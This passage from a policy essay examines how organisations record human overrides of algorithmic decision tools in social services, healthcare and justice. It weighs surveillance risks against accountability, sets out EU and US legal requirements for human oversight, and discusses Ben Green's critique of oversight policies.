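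Opinions differed more about feedback on past decisions. Four of the six people asked thought it would be at least somewhat helpful, and one imagined a friendly contest between colleagues. Two feared that managers would use it to monitor them, even though the interviewers had asked them to imagine feedback that nobody else could see. Staff also objected to judging a decision by whether the child was later removed from home. One supervisor suggested counting only what happened within 90 days, because a family's circumstances can change completely after that.

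Kawakami and colleagues did not build working versions, so it is unknown whether staff would write useful justifications on a busy day. The 12 participants were also experienced with one unusually well-studied tool. Still, their answers suggest that at least some workers will accept a record of their overrides if it gives them more control over the output.

### How a record can do harm

The fear of surveillance is reasonable. Allegheny workers told the same researchers that existing performance measures pressured them not to disagree with the score "too often". NaviHealth's length-of-stay target is an extreme example of such pressure. If a record identifies the worker, a manager can discipline her for each override, and counting her overrides will usually be easier than finding out whether they were right.

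Singh and colleagues propose a design that could easily be used this way. It includes a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in their skills, and it sets a falling override rate as a target for skilled and less skilled clinicians alike. They expect overrides to fall as the recommendations improve and clinicians learn to carry them out. But the rate would also fall if clinicians clicked "accept" and then did something else, or stopped thinking about the recommendation. Singh and colleagues recognise the danger of uncritical acceptance, and would check decisions against patients' outcomes. But a manager under pressure may look only at the override rate, which is available months before the outcomes.

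Closer recording can also make workarounds harder to detect. If caseworkers learn that the software saves every version of the form, some will decide on the answers before they open it. Nobody can then find an override that an evaluator could otherwise have inferred. Poland's employment counsellors could already hide overrides this way, because the ministry recorded changes of profile but not how counsellors picked the answers.

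The client may have the most to lose from a recorded override. An auditor who reads the note about the violent partner could learn that the form contains a false answer and which client to remove from the housing list. The Danish caseworkers who sorted unemployed people into "light" and "heavy" cases also had reasons not to write the labels down. Later officials may treat a recorded label as a fact about the person.

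Careful design can reduce some of these risks. The housing agency could learn without clients' names that caseworkers have ticked "serious health problem" 200 times for people who are not ill. The count and the most common reason would be enough for it to add a question about violence. A separate team could hold the detailed records and give managers only totals for groups large enough that no one could be identified. The agency could also promise not to reopen cases because of what workers report.

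Such promises may not hold, because a court can order an employer to hand over records, as one ordered UnitedHealth to do, and a new director can abandon a predecessor's policy. Full anonymity would protect the caseworker better, but then nobody could ask her what she meant or check what happened to the client.

Leaving overrides unrecorded doesn't reliably protect workers either. If the housing agency discovers the false tick anyway, the caseworker has no record from the time to show that she was trying to help. The next client fleeing violence will also still need a caseworker who knows which box to tick.

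### What the law requires

European and American law requires human involvement in many automated decisions, but none of the main provisions expressly requires an organisation to keep a record of both the override and the reason for it.

| Provision | What it requires | Must the override and its reason be kept? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, so that others can trace and monitor how they work | No |
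| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using the system must appoint competent overseers, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months | Only if the logs happen to include them |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing | No |
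| US Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it | No |
| California's SB 1120, in force since 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary | No |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems for deciding who gets public benefits, assessing job applicants and helping judges. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

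Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer the power to reject a system's output, but an organisation could provide this through a "reject" button that staff are afraid to use. Article 12 comes closest to requiring a record of human review in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, but they need not include why someone rejected one.

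Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for judging overrides. Allegheny's tool predicts outcomes over the next two years, so an agency that deleted its logs for a similar tool after six months would lose them 18 months before it could check the predictions. Public records laws may require the agency to keep the case file longer, but the file may hold only the final inputs and decision.

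GDPR Article 22 gives organisations an indirect reason to record when staff disagree with automated outputs. If staff approve every output without thinking, a regulator may conclude that the decisions are effectively automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation that could show when and why its staff departed from the score would have better evidence that people were deciding. It might also be tempted to encourage a few token overrides to produce that evidence.

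The American insurance rules focus on denials. Under Medicare's February 2024 guidance, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end payment based on that prediction alone. The plan must also give the patient the reasons for a denial. It can meet these duties without storing the predicted length of stay alongside the case manager's view. If she recommends five more days and a physician refuses them, the denial letter will give the physician's reasons but might not mention her recommendation.

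### Human oversight as an excuse

Recording overrides might not make the human oversight that these laws require effective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and bring in biases of their own. The policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, since an agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. That official also takes the blame when something goes wrong.

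Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public or its representatives could then review and reject the plan. Poland's labour ministry would have struggled to meet these requirements, because it gave counsellors the final decision but they rarely changed a profile.

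The evidence from Allegheny County is a partial reply to Green, because staff there did compensate for many of the tool's wrong scores. Green's argument allows for this, since Green asks agencies for evidence and doesn't rule out that they could find some. But the county introduced the tool years before researchers produced that evidence.

Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A driver with a good excuse for speeding may want to explain it to someone with the authority to consider it, as Dutch prosecutors once had, even if prosecutors on average make no better decisions than the automated system. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it does not justify relying on that person to catch the system's errors.

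Green's proposal is difficult in practice because evidence of how staff respond to a tool can come only from its use. Agencies could still start with a small randomised trial and expand the tool's use only if the trial goes well. In criminal justice, at least, the research so far gives little support to confident claims on either side. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers know little about how responses vary between judges and settings.

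Green's criticism also applies to override records. A manager at the Riyadh hospitals could truthfully have told a regulator that the software required doctors to select a reason for each of their 4.2 million overrides.
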